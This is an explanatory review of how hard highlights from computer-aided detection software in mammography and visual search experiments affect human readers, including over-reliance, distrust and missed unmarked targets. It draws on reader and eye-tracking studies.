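# Hard Automated Highlights in Visual Search: Over-Reliance, Distrust and Missed Unmarked Targets

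## What a hard highlight is and how it can cost the searcher

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that points a human searcher to suspicious places in an image and leaves the decision to the human. Radiologists use it to look for tumours on X-rays and scans, and satellite image analysts use similar programs to look for particular buildings or types of vegetation. CAD usually produces a hard highlight, which is a box, circle or arrow that either appears at a place or does not. The highlight helps people find a marked target, but it can also make them more likely to miss an unmarked one. People who see many marks on harmless places may also start to ignore marks altogether. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to measure these harms and determine when they outweigh the benefits.

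A radiologist is reading a screening mammogram, a breast X-ray of a woman with no symptoms. The screen shows four images, two views of each breast, and software has drawn a circle on one of them. The radiologist must decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. The circle is fairly simple to deal with, because the radiologist only has to judge whether the tissue inside it could be cancer. The unmarked tissue is harder. The radiologist can search it as carefully as if the software did not exist, or can take the absence of marks as a sign that there is little to find.

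### How a score becomes a mark

The circle comes from a classifier, a program that scores how likely each region of an image is to contain a target. Developers train it on many images whose outcome they already know. One commercial mammography program, Transpara, searches all four views for soft-tissue lesions and for microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be an early sign of cancer. It then combines its findings into suspicious regions and scores each one from 1 to 100, according to *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*.

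A satellite example shows how scores become marks. Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, built a classifier to find fast-food restaurants in aerial views of American towns. It computed the probability that a 100-by-100-pixel patch of the photograph contained at least part of a restaurant. Repeating this across the photograph gave a map of probabilities, which they smoothed. A short routine then drew a red square at the highest value on the map, erased the values around it so that squares would not overlap, and went on to the next highest value. It stopped when no remaining value reached 0.5.

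That stopping value is the threshold, and it discards most of what the classifier has computed. Places that score 0.49 and 0.01 look identical because neither has a box. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes mammography software that works the same way, showing a region only if it scores at least 10 out of 100. The radiologist therefore cannot tell whether the classifier registered nothing in unmarked tissue or gave a cancer there a score of 9. Less information is lost above the threshold, since several current programs print the score beside the mark. A soft highlight, which shades each place according to the classifier's confidence, would keep the information both above and below the threshold.

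People choose the classifier's threshold, trading missed targets against false marks (marks where there is no target). In an invented example, software scores the mammograms of 1,000 women, ten of whom have one cancer each. The cancers score 92, 85, 71, 64, 58, 47, 33, 26, 15 and 6. Many harmless regions also get a score, mostly a low one.

| Threshold | Cancers marked | Cancers unmarked | False marks | Share of marks that are right |
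|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 1 in 6 |
| 40 | 6 | 4 | 78 | 1 in 14 |
| 20 | 8 | 2 | 296 | 1 in 38 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 711 | 1 in 80 |

Lowering the threshold from 60 to 10 marks five more cancers but also adds 691 false marks. The cancer that scores 6 is still unmarked.

Real thresholds vary widely, even for a single product. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* used the program Lunit INSIGHT MMG with a threshold of 10, which had caught about 90% of cancers in the program's tuning data. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* set the same program at 40, intending it to clear healthy women as often as the average screening radiologist does. *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* (Han, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested several thresholds on lesions that radiologists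 had already judged suspicious. Raising the threshold from 35 to 63 lowered the share of cancers flagged from 80% to 72% and raised the share of benign lesions left unflagged from 78% to 95%.

False marks are common even with a good classifier, because it checks many patches in each image and can wrongly mark any of them. Kneusel and Mozer's program correctly cleared 99.5% of the empty patches in its test set, yet it drew an average of six boxes per photograph, and no photograph contained more than one restaurant.

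### Four situations

A searcher who works with marks can face four situations, each with its own errors.

| Situation | Right response | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target marked | Examine the mark, report the target | The searcher dismisses the mark as another false one |
| Target unmarked | Find the target without help | The searcher never looks there, looks too briefly, or looks and decides it is harmless |
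| False mark | Examine the mark, reject it | The searcher reports a target that does not exist, or spends time there that another place needed |
| Nothing marked, nothing there | Search and clear the image | The searcher reports a harmless spot, or goes on searching for longer than necessary |

A false highlight and a missed target can occur together. The circle on the left breast may be false while the right breast holds an unmarked cancer. *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader* shows an example of each error from a screening programme. The software left a suspicious lesion unmarked in a 59-year-old woman, and it marked the left breast of a 58-year-old woman who had no lesion.

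Rejecting a mark is usually correct, so it is easy to dismiss the occasional true mark with the rest. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a clinical study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of marks.

The unmarked target matters most here, and eye-tracking research distinguishes three ways of missing it. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) reviews this scheme, which the radiology researcher Harold Kundel and colleagues developed. In a search error, the eyes never land on the target. In a recognition error, they land on it briefly and move on. In a decision error, the reader looks at it for a long time, or returns to it, but still does not report it. When clinicians searched chest X-rays for lung nodules without computer help, decision errors made up about 45% of their misses. A mark can draw the eyes to a place they would have skipped, but it helps less if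 the reader has already studied the spot and judged it harmless. The absence of a mark could contribute to all three kinds of error, including decision errors if a reader who is unsure about a shadow treats the lack of a mark as evidence that it is benign.

### The measures

Sensitivity is the share of targets found, and specificity is the share of target-free images called clear. Both measures apply to the software, to a person working alone and to the two together. A high score for the software does not guarantee one for the pair.

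A searcher can raise sensitivity by reporting more items as targets, but this lowers specificity. Researchers therefore also use d-prime, which measures how well a searcher separates targets from non-targets, regardless of how readily they say "target". To compute it, they convert the rates of correct detections and false alarms into positions on a standard bell curve, then subtract the false-alarm value from the detection value. A searcher who detects 80% of targets with 20% false alarms has a d-prime of about 1.7. So does a more cautious searcher who detects 50% with just under 5% false alarms. If marks moved a radiologist from the first pattern to the second, the radiologist would miss an additional 30% of all cancers, even though their ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue had not changed.

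Prevalence is the share of images that contain a target. It is below 1% in breast screening, but experiments usually set it much higher so that a few hundred images are enough.

Compliance means acting when the system signals, for example by accepting a mark. Reliance means not acting when the system gives no signal, for example by passing over an unmarked region. Either can be sensible. If the invented software is set to a threshold of 40 and each mark falls on a different woman, 916 women have no mark, and four of them have cancer. A radiologist who cleared all 916 without looking would be right 912 times but would miss four of the ten cancers. The absence of a mark lowers a woman's chance of having cancer only from 1% to about 0.4%.

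### Counting gains and losses

Marks can't be assumed harmless, because nobody can be sure that a reader searches in the same way once the marks are there. If the reader searched just as well with the software as without it, the marks would do no harm, and the pair would miss a cancer only when both overlooked it. A reader who overlooks 20% of cancers and software that overlooks another, unrelated 20% would together overlook 4%. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, set out this model but rejected it, because the reader's search may change and because some cancers are hard for people and software alike, so their misses are related.

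They replaced it with a rule that assumes nothing about how readers behave. The reader's miss rate is the miss rate on marked cancers times the share of cancers marked, plus the miss rate on unmarked cancers times the share unmarked. Setting that against unaided search, in which people search the same images and see no marks, gives the net effect:

**Net change in targets found = (share of targets marked × gain on marked targets) − (share of targets unmarked × loss on unmarked targets)**

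The gain is how much more often people find marked targets than they do in unaided search, and the loss is how much less often they find unmarked ones. Comparing marked with unmarked targets would be misleading because the cancers that software leaves unmarked tend to be faint ones that people also miss unaided.

Suppose the software marks 80 of 100 cancers. Without marks, readers find 56 of those 80 and 10 of the other 20, for a total of 66. With marks, they find 60 of the 80 and 6 of the 20, which is also 66. Detection rises by 5 percentage points for marked cancers and falls by 20 for unmarked ones, but the total doesn't change. A study that reported only the total would show no effect, even though readers now miss cancers they would have found without the marks.

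With 80% of targets marked, the total falls only if the loss on unmarked targets is more than four times the gain on marked ones. With 90% marked, the loss has to be more than nine times the gain. Better classifiers therefore reduce the effect of the loss on the total, even if each unmarked target becomes no easier to find. Experiments can overstate the net harm, since researchers who want to study unmarked targets may include many more of them than a clinic would see. If half of the cancers in the example had no mark, the same gain and loss would produce a net fall of 7.5 points.

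An average over readers can also hide opposing effects. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) treated the net effect as the share of decisions the software aided minus the share it hindered, and reanalysed a trial that had found no significant average effect. Weaker readers gained 0.016 in sensitivity on easier cancers, while the strongest readers lost 0.145 on difficult ones. The second figure comes from an exploratory analysis of six readers and 15 cancers, so its exact size deserves little weight, but the contrast does show how an average near zero can arise.

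The mix of cases matters to developers too. Strigini and colleagues gave an example in which 90% of cancers are easy and readers detect them nearly as well when the software misses them. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers by a factor of ten lowered the readers' overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, while the same improvement on the difficult 10% lowered it to 17.1%.

### Over-reliance, distrust and the dilemma

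Kneusel and Mozer describe two ways marks could do harm. If the software seems reliable, people may come to depend on it more than its accuracy justifies and overlook targets it has not marked. This over-reliance, or complacency, is part of a wider tendency called automation bias, in which people follow a system's advice, or treat the absence of an alert as advice, instead of checking for themselves. Over-reliance increases the loss on unmarked targets. If the software seems unreliable, people spend effort ignoring it and may discount it even where it would help. This distrust, or disuse, reduces the gain on marked targets, and the marks may still be a distraction.

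A lower threshold leaves fewer targets unmarked but produces more of the false marks that lead to distrust; a higher one does the reverse. Strigini and colleagues allowed that, with experience, readers could become better at catching the software's failures as well as more complacent about them. But cancers are rare in screening, and unmarked cancers are rarer still, so readers seldom have the chance to notice how often the software misses one.

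Hard highlights can do more harm than good. One answer would be to let software do the whole search, but Kneusel and Mozer set this aside because experts in medicine and remote sensing were "not yet willing or able to hand the reins to automated methods".

Better software has made it harder to defend leaving the final decision to a person on grounds of accuracy alone. In tests described in clearance documents from the FDA (2024), the American medical device regulator, the mammography program MammoScreen 3 alone separated cancers from healthy cases better than unaided radiologists did, and about as well as radiologists who were using it. The same documents state that the medical professional "remains the sole decision-maker".

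## The first reader experiments: circles on chest x-rays and mammograms

When a person makes the final decision, a mark's value depends on how it changes that person's search. The first experiments on this used circles placed without detection software. Harold Kundel's group at the University of Pennsylvania recorded radiologists' eye movements over chest X-rays, circled the places where their eyes had lingered, and asked for a second look. The radiologists found more tumours and raised fewer false alarms than on a second look without circles. Circles around likely places, chosen without eye recordings, also helped. Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel (1993), in *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images*, ran five more experiments to find out why a plain circle helped so much.

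### A circle that carries no information

The readers were radiology residents, doctors in specialist training who had read X-rays for about two and a half years. They saw 40 chest X-rays, 20 of which each contained one simulated tumour, faint enough that readers would normally miss it more than half the time. The researchers drew a circle around each tumour, slightly off centre, and around a matching patch of anatomy in each of the 20 clear images. Before most images, two short lines on a grey screen showed the resident which region to judge. The X-ray then appeared for a fifth of a second, with or without the circle, and the resident rated how likely the region was to contain a tumour.

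Krupinski and colleagues scored these ratings by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a random tumour as more suspicious than a random clear region. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Five residents who searched freely for 15 seconds per image scored 0.50. Showing them where to look raised the score to 0.61, and adding the circle raised it to 0.77. In a second group of four residents, the circle still helped when they saw the image for two seconds.

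Half of the circles held a tumour and half did not, so residents could not infer from a circle whether a tumour was there. Marks from real software are informative, so skipping unmarked tissue can be sensible. Skipping it was not justified in these experiments, so a change in performance suggests an effect on attention. The two lines also appeared in both versions, so knowing where to look does not fully explain the circle's benefit.

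The fifth experiment tested tumour detection outside the circle. Krupinski and colleagues added a tumour just beyond the region in half of the images. They told four new residents that the region and the ring around it each had an even chance of containing a tumour, and that whether one contained a tumour gave no clue about the other. The residents judged both areas.

| | Without circle | With circle |
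|---|---|---|
| Tumours found inside the region | 59% | 81% |
| False alarms inside the region | 44% | 36% |
| Tumours found in the surrounding ring | 35% | 18% |
| False alarms in the surrounding ring | 16% | 15% |

The circle nearly halved the share of outer tumours that residents found. Their false alarms in the outer ring hardly changed, so general caution about that area can't explain the loss. The d-prime for the ring, calculated from these rates, fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1. Each zone held 20 tumours, so the gain inside the circle and the loss outside it almost cancelled, and the share of all tumours found rose only from 47% to just under 50%. Residents were no more likely to miss an outer tumour after reporting an inner one, which suggests that they didn't simply stop looking after finding something.

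Another experiment, with ten residents, helps to explain the effect. Blanking out three quarters of the image around the region reduced false alarms without a circle from 43% to 29%, about the rate with a circle on the full image. When the circle was present, blanking made almost no difference. The circle seems to work like a mask over the surrounding anatomy, stopping harmless structures there from confusing the reader but also hiding real tumours. Eye recordings from four other residents fit this account, since their gaze spread less widely when the circle was present.

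The loss outside the circle is less certain than the gain inside it. The evidence for the loss is 80 judgements per condition from four people, and the statistical test treated those judgements as independent. When Krupinski and colleagues instead compared ROC areas for the ring, the fall from 0.62 to 0.56 was not statistically significant. The images also disappeared before the residents could move their eyes, so they had to judge the ring with peripheral vision. The researchers did not test whether the loss would still occur with longer viewing.

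### Accuracy and timing

In a 2001 experiment, Bin Zheng and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh asked board-certified radiologists to read mammograms on a monitor, and varied the share of targets marked and the number of false marks. Poller, Zheng and colleagues describe the set-up in a companion paper about one reader who ignored every marked region. The 120 mammograms showed 57 confirmed masses and 38 clusters of microcalcifications. One of the five display versions had no marks. The other four combined two detection rates, with 90% or 50% of the abnormalities marked, and two false-mark rates, with an average of 0.5 or 2 per image. This left about ten of the 95 abnormalities unmarked at the higher detection rate and about 48 at the lower one.

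According to Kneusel and Mozer, the marks improved the radiologists' performance when the program marked 90% of targets and made 0.5 false marks per image. When the program marked a smaller share of targets or made more false marks, the marks made performance worse, mainly because the radiologists missed more of the unmarked targets.

The extra false marks did not change how many targets lacked a mark, so the radiologists must have become worse at finding the unmarked targets. This fits better with marks using up attention, whether or not the reader believes them, than with distrust. A reader who noticed that the marks were poor and stopped trusting them should have searched the rest of the image more carefully. Over-reliance could still have contributed if the radiologists did not notice that the versions differed in accuracy.

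D'Orsi (2001) titled a two-page editorial in the same issue of *Radiology* *Computer-aided detection: There is no free lunch*. Kneusel and Mozer later used the phrase to make the general point that marks can do more harm than good. Zheng's experiment supports this only for less accurate marks, since accurate ones improved the radiologists' performance overall.

Showing marks only after a radiologist has searched the whole image might keep their benefit without narrowing that first search. *Detection and classification performance levels of mammographic masses under different computer-aided detection* (Zheng, Swensson and colleagues, 2004) compared marks shown with the image to marks shown after a first interpretation. According to Kneusel and Mozer, simultaneous marks made radiologists worse at detecting masses and at judging whether they were benign or malignant, and radiologists again missed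 more unmarked targets. Marks shown after the first interpretation had little effect.

Marks that have little effect do little harm but also give little help. A radiologist who has reached a decision may be slow to change it, and a mark on a place the radiologist has already dismissed adds only the information that the software flagged it. Later experiments on timing used much rarer targets.

The evidence for the finding about benign and malignant masses is less consistent than the evidence that marks impair detection of unmarked masses. In an earlier paper, reprinted in Gur (2002), *Remote Patient Management in a Mammographic Screening Environment in Underserved Areas*, Zheng's group had suggested that once a radiologist had found a mass, the accuracy of the marks did not affect the judgement of whether it was benign or malignant.

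### When the software is silent or marks the wrong place

Software can miss a woman's cancer by leaving all her images unmarked or by marking only harmless places. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied both failures in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. They started from a British trial of the R2 ImageChecker, an early commercial program for film mammograms, in which 50 readers judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with marks and once without. The marks made no significant difference to the readers' average sensitivity or specificity. But the program had failed on only about 16 of the cancers, too few to show how its failures affected readers.

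Alberdi and colleagues therefore assembled 60 new cases, including 30 cancers. The program had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong places in 11, and left 9 unmarked. Twenty readers from the trial (12 radiologists, 7 radiographers trained to read mammograms, and 1 breast clinician) judged the cases with the marks available. The researchers did not warn them that the program would miss two thirds of these cancers, up from roughly 30% in the trial.

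The readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. The software might have misled them, or these cancers might have been unusually hard to see. To find out, the researchers showed the same films without marks to 19 other readers, who recalled 68%. The table shows how often each group failed to recall women with cancer.

| What the program had done | Cancers | Missed without marks | Missed with marks | Difference |
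|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 10% | 19% | +9 points |
| Marked only the wrong place | 11 | 34% | 47% | +13 points |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 54% | 79% | +25 points |

These figures contradict Kneusel and Mozer's later claim that, in this study, marking the wrong location led to twice as many missed targets as marking no location. Readers with marks missed 47% of the wrongly marked cancers and 79% of the unmarked ones. The unmarked cancers were harder to find even for readers without marks, but misses still rose more for these cancers when readers had marks (by 25 percentage points) than for the wrongly marked ones (by 13).

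Alberdi and colleagues' scoring may hide some of the harm from wrong marks. They counted a decision as correct if the reader recalled a woman with cancer, whatever had prompted the recall. A recall prompted by a false mark on the healthy breast would therefore have counted as finding the cancer.

The comparison between the groups has weaknesses too. The researchers planned the group without marks only after seeing the first results, so they could not assign readers at random. Readers with marks did nine points worse even on the ten correctly marked cancers, where the software should have helped. That gap was not statistically significant, but it might reflect a more cautious group of readers. If the same gap applied to every cancer, the remaining difference would be only about four points in cases with wrong marks and 16 in cases with no marks.

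Six experienced readers also reviewed all 30 cancers with the answers in front of them, and the researchers concluded that six were probably invisible on the films. When those six were excluded, readers with marks still found fewer of the unmarked cancers than readers without marks did (33% against 54%) and fewer of the wrongly marked ones (55% against 67%). Only five unmarked cancers remained in that comparison.

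When the program had marked nothing, readers who used it cleared 94% of healthy women, compared with 88% for readers without it. The absence of marks therefore seems to have made readers more willing to clear a case, whether or not the woman had cancer. Part of the drop in sensitivity therefore came from readers being less willing to recall women. Calculated from the overall averages, d-prime was about 1.3 with the program and 1.5 without, a smaller gap than the 16-point drop in sensitivity might suggest.

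Such reliance can be reasonable. The ImageChecker put at least one mark on most healthy women's mammograms, so a mark was weak evidence of cancer, and the absence of marks was stronger evidence against it. If a program marks 90% of women with cancer and 70% of healthy women, for example, a mark raises the odds of cancer by less than a third, while the absence of any mark cuts them by two thirds. The readers had learned what to expect from the program in the earlier trial, where few unmarked women had cancer, but nine of the 27 unmarked women in the new set did.

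Many readers seem not to have noticed the change. Ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire. Four of those ten thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the absence of marks could lead readers to search less thoroughly, or to make a decision error, in which they see the cancer but dismiss it. They had told readers to examine the films as usual before looking at the marks, which were on separate paper printouts. If readers followed that instruction, decision errors are the more likely cause. But nobody recorded readers' decisions before they saw the marks, so the instruction was a weaker safeguard than a separate first interpretation.

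In a study led by Dr. Taplin, the same 19 radiologists read 341 screening mammograms with and without CAD, which avoided the problem of comparing different groups. Overall sensitivity did not change. But when CAD failed to mark a visible lesion, the radiologists were less likely to recommend further tests than when they read without it, according to Patient Care Online's *mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer*. This makes it harder to attribute Alberdi's result to a more cautious group of readers.

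### Which readers gained and which lost

Povyakalo and colleagues' finding of opposite effects on strong and weak readers came from this same British trial. Every reader had judged the cases both with and without marks, so the researchers could compare each reader's two decisions on the same cancer. They defined a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without marks, and a reader's ability as the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, also without marks. They then used a statistical model to estimate the chance of recall with and without marks for every combination of difficulty and ability, and took the difference as the effect of CAD.

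The model's results suggested a dividing line at an ability score of 0.65, which only six of the 50 readers reached. Without marks, these six recalled 40% of the 15 most difficult cancers and the other 44 recalled 29%. The loss of 14.5 percentage points with marks would leave the top six at about 26%, so the marks may have removed their whole advantage on these cancers.

The data don't establish that missing or misplaced marks caused the loss among the best readers. These readers may have given up correct suspicions when the software didn't mark the same spot. The program had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 difficult ones. But when Povyakalo and colleagues looked separately at correctly marked cancers and the others, they found no statistically significant effect on the best readers in either group.

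Chance could also account for some of the loss, which amounts to about 13 decisions. The researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects appeared. A reader could also have reached the top six partly through luck in the unaided session, which would not carry over to the session with marks. Povyakalo and colleagues argued that this was unlikely to matter much because ability and sensitivity were not significantly correlated, but the p-value was 0.08, so this is weak reassurance. The original trial team had looked for different effects on more and less able readers and found none. The finding is best treated as a reason to test strong readers separately in a larger study.

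### What these designs cannot show

None of these experiments can show how many cancers a screening programme would miss because of the marks. Cancers made up a third of the cases in the British trial and half in Alberdi's set, far more than in screening. Alberdi's two groups saw the same cases, so the high prevalence alone does not explain the gap between them. It could still affect the size of the gap, because people who expect many cancers may search unmarked images harder than they would in a clinic.

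Gur's report shows that radiologists can behave differently in a test than in the clinic. Five radiologists reviewed 310 screening cases, without computer marks, to try out a system for sending mammograms over telephone lines. They recalled between 27% and 55% of the women, with an average of 39%, whereas 13.5% had been recalled in the clinic. Gur gave three reasons: the radiologists knew their decisions would not affect patients, they assumed the researchers had included many cancers, and they had no earlier images or reports for comparison. Radiologists this ready to recall women may be less easily reassured by an unmarked image, so a laboratory test could understate the harm from missing marks as well as overstate it.

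Larger samples of cases do not solve the problem without a suitable comparison. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* covered 315 cancers and 861 healthy cases, and found that readers' decisions to recall were strongly associated with marks. But software tends to mark the same suspicious-looking tissue that readers notice, so the association alone cannot show how many women the same readers would have recalled without the marks.

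The software is also old. The ImageChecker averaged about two marks per case in one early evaluation, and its most common failures may differ from those of a current program. But missing marks still cause harm with newer programs. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that radiologists using current AI found fewer of the cancers the AI had missed than radiologists working unaided.

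## Letters hidden in noise: where the eyes go when a computer marks the display

In Krupinski's experiment, a circle made residents miss tumours just outside it, but they saw each X-ray for only a fifth of a second and could not move their eyes. Radiologists in a clinic can look around the whole image. In *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere With Visual Search?* (2012), Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe let people search freely and recorded where they looked. Trafton Drew told Ridley (*CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*) that adding information should improve performance, but that studies of CAD had found mixed results and smaller gains than he would have predicted.

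### Hard to see or hard to identify

Forty-seven people with no training in radiology looked for a T among Ls scattered over cloud-like noise. A T and an L are made of the same two strokes, so a searcher usually has to attend to a letter to tell which it is. Half of the displays contained one T. The observers clicked on the T if they found it and on an "absent" button if they did not, then rated their confidence. An eye tracker recorded their gaze 1,000 times a second.

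About half of the observers had help from a simulated CAD program, which marked 75% of the Ts and 10% of the Ls. The researchers told them to use the marks but warned that the program would sometimes miss a T or mark an L. The other observers searched the same displays without marks. Each of the two experiments compared groups of only about 12 people.

Real software tends to miss the same faint targets that people miss, but the simulated program had no such tendency. Detection without marks can therefore serve as the baseline for both marked and unmarked targets.

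The two experiments differed in what made the search difficult. In experiment 1, heavy noise hid the letters, but the Ts and Ls looked quite different once found, so the marks helped mainly by showing people where to look. In experiment 2, the researchers thinned the noise and made the Ts and Ls more alike. The letters were now easy to see but hard to tell apart, so the marks served mainly as a second opinion on what a letter was.

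Radiologists face both problems, and a mark might not carry the same risk in each.

### Experiment 1: more targets found, but fewer unmarked ones

Observers found 81% of the targets when the display had no marks. Marks raised detection to 97% for marked targets but lowered it to 56% for unmarked ones.

The net-change formula combines the two effects. Of every 100 targets, 75 were marked, and a 16-point gain on those adds 12 detections. The other 25 were unmarked, and a 25-point loss on those removes about 6. The net gain is about 6 detections, which raises the detection rate from 81% to 87%.

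Drew described the outcome less favourably to Ridley, saying that the benefit for marked targets was "roughly balanced by the cost of unmarked targets". That doesn't match the count of targets found, where the gain was about twice the loss. It fits d-prime better, which also depends on false alarms and did not reliably improve. A small rise in false alarms would be enough to cancel the gain. For example, if observers without marks had reported a T in 5% of the empty displays, their d-prime would have been about 2.5, the same as for observers who found 87% of the targets but reported a T in 8% of the empty displays. With so few people per group, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement. Ridley reports a significant gain in "sensitivity" for this experiment, which seems to refer to the marked targets.

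The same figures give a break-even point, the share of targets a program would have to mark for the gain and the loss to cancel:

**16 × share marked = 25 × share unmarked**

Observers would find as many targets with marks as without them if the program marked 25/41 of the targets, or about 61%. If it marked 50%, they would find between four and five fewer targets per 100 than without marks, and if it marked 90%, about 12 more.

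This calculation counts only targets found, not false alarms. It also assumes that people would find 97% of marked targets and 56% of unmarked ones whatever share of targets the program marked. That is doubtful, because people can notice how good a program is. They may search the unmarked areas more carefully if the program is poor, which would reduce the loss, and hardly search them at all if it is very good.

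Even extreme reliance on a very good program would not necessarily lower the overall share of targets found. If the program marked 90% of the targets and observers found none of the rest, they would still find 87% overall. But they would miss unmarked targets that they could easily have found alone.

### When people adjust to the program

In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (2024), Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew used a similar task to test marks of different accuracy. They analysed results from 163 people, most of whom took part online. Each display had 12 letters over noise textured like breast tissue, and one display in three contained a T. One group saw no marks. For the other two groups, every display with a T had one red circle, which surrounded the T 75% of the time for one group and 25% for the other. Half of the displays without a T also had a circle, always around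 an L. The researchers did not tell either group how accurate the circles were.

| | No circles | Circle on 75% of targets | Circle on 25% of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked targets found | – | 89% | 84% |
| Unmarked targets found | – | 42% | 62% |
| All targets found | 63% | 78% | 67% |
| Time to clear an empty display with a false mark | – | 3.3 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Time to clear an empty display with no mark | 4.4 seconds | 3.5 seconds | 4.4 seconds |

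With the more accurate circles, people missed many more unmarked targets, as in Drew's first experiment. This increase disappeared with the less accurate circles. People still used these circles, since they found 84% of the targets inside them, but they also searched the other letters about as well as people who had no circles.

These results show how wrong the fixed-behaviour assumption can be. In the group with accurate circles, detection rose by 26 points for marked targets and fell by 21 for unmarked ones. If people had behaved the same way when the program marked only 25% of targets, overall detection would have fallen by about nine points, to 54%. The second group, which worked with that program, found 67%, slightly more than people without circles, although that difference was not statistically significant.

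The change in behaviour was partly sensible, because searching on was more worthwhile when the circles were inaccurate. Based on the design, I calculate that a person who found an L inside a circle still had a 20% chance of finding a T elsewhere if the circles were accurate, and a 43% chance if they were not. When Moher and colleagues asked participants about the circles afterwards, the two groups gave different estimates of their accuracy, so they had noticed at least some of the difference.

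Zheng's radiologists missed more unmarked abnormalities when the marks were less accurate, so they don't seem to have adjusted as well as Moher's participants. The radiologists saw several versions of the program, whereas each of Moher's participants saw one version for 300 trials after 50 practice trials with feedback. People may need enough cases, and feedback when a program is wrong, to learn how far to trust it. Screening offers few chances to learn this way. Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, found that all-or-nothing marks did more harm when fewer displays contained a target.

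### Experiment 2: no clear benefit and no clear cost

When the letters were easy to see but hard to tell apart, the marks neither improved performance nor significantly reduced detection of unmarked targets. With about 12 people per group, a small loss could have gone unnoticed, but the contrast with the 25-point loss in experiment 1 is large.

One explanation is that people in experiment 2 did not need the marks to guide their search, because they could see every letter and go from one to the next. In experiment 1, letters were hard to find, and a mark gave people an easy place to look. Relying on the marks saved effort but left the unmarked letters hidden in the noise. If this is right, marks help most when letters are hard to find, which is also when they do the most harm.

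The lack of any benefit in experiment 2 is harder to explain. The program marked 75% of Ts and 10% of Ls, so a mark raised the odds that a letter was a T rather than an L 7.5-fold. People who were unsure about a letter should have been able to use that information. They may have distrusted the mark once they could see the letter for themselves, or they may not have known how much weight to give it.

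Later experiments support the idea that marks help people find things, but they also suggest that the distinction isn't absolute. In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025) put a yellow box around every letter in a noisy display, which showed where the letters were without suggesting which one was the T. Twenty students searched the displays with and without boxes. The boxes clearly reduced misses only for the faintest targets. Eye tracking suggested that they worked mainly by drawing people's gaze to places they would otherwise have skipped. People had looked at most of the faint targets they still missed, but hadn't recognised them.

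*Greater benefits of deep learning-based computer-aided detection systems for finding small signals* (Klein, Karmakar and colleagues, 2024) used boxes from a real neural network. Sixteen students searched simulated breast scans for either a tiny calcium-like speck or a larger mass. Some scans were a single slice, and others were a stack of 64 slices that the students scrolled through. The speck was easy to miss in the stack because the students could not look directly at every part of every slice, and people see small details poorly away from the centre of their gaze.

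The boxes raised the area under the ROC curve for specks in the stack by 0.098, which was 0.066 more than the gain in a single slice. Students who had looked at the least of the images tended to gain the most. This fits the view that marks help people find targets. But the boxes also raised the area under the curve by 0.076 for masses in a single slice, where Klein and colleagues had expected the main difficulty to be recognising the mass after looking at it. Marks can therefore help people identify targets in some tasks, although Drew's second experiment found no such benefit.

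### What the eye tracker recorded

In Drew's first experiment, search errors were part of the problem: people with marks more often failed to look at unmarked targets at all. Ridley reports that they also spent much more time on marked places and less on the rest of the display. Radiologists who use current AI also give more of their attention to suspicious areas, according to RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*.

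Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe also estimated how much of each display people had covered. An eye tracker records only the point where someone is looking, but people also see some of the area around it. The researchers therefore assumed a field of view around each fixation (a brief pause of the eyes) and added up the area these fields covered. In both experiments, people who were shown marks covered less of the display.

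In experiment 1, however, people's gaze covered only slightly less of the display when it was marked (40.5%) than when it was not (42.4%). Coverage fell by less than 5% in relative terms, while detection of unmarked targets fell by almost a third. If detection had fallen in proportion to coverage, it would have dropped by only about four points, from 81% to 77%.

The overall coverage figure could understate the change because it includes the marked places. Two people can cover the same total area while one covers more of the marks and fewer of the unmarked letters. Even so, the coverage result is weak evidence that people searched less thoroughly in experiment 1. The difference also disappeared when the researchers assumed a wider field of view. Wider fields overlap more and fill gaps between fixations, so different patterns of eye movements can produce similar coverage.

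The statistical tests also call for some caution. They had 48 and 50 degrees of freedom, which for a comparison of two groups would imply at least 50 values per experiment. Only 47 people took part across both experiments, so some must have contributed more than one value. Values from the same person are not independent, and treating them as if they were can make a difference look more certain than it is.

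Reduced coverage alone also doesn't easily explain the difference between the two experiments. The drop in coverage was statistically clearer in experiment 2, where people had no significant loss on unmarked targets. The letters in that experiment stood out better from the noise, so people may have been able to notice them from further away without covering as much of the display.

In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) asked 52 non-experts to search synthetic images for clusters of microcalcifications, and showed the marks only after a first search. Here too, people covered less of the image in the first search when they knew that marks would follow than when no marks were coming, but they found the unmarked targets about as often, with no significant loss. The marks were not yet on the screen, so they could not have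 drawn the eyes away. The expectation of help seems to have been enough to change how people searched.

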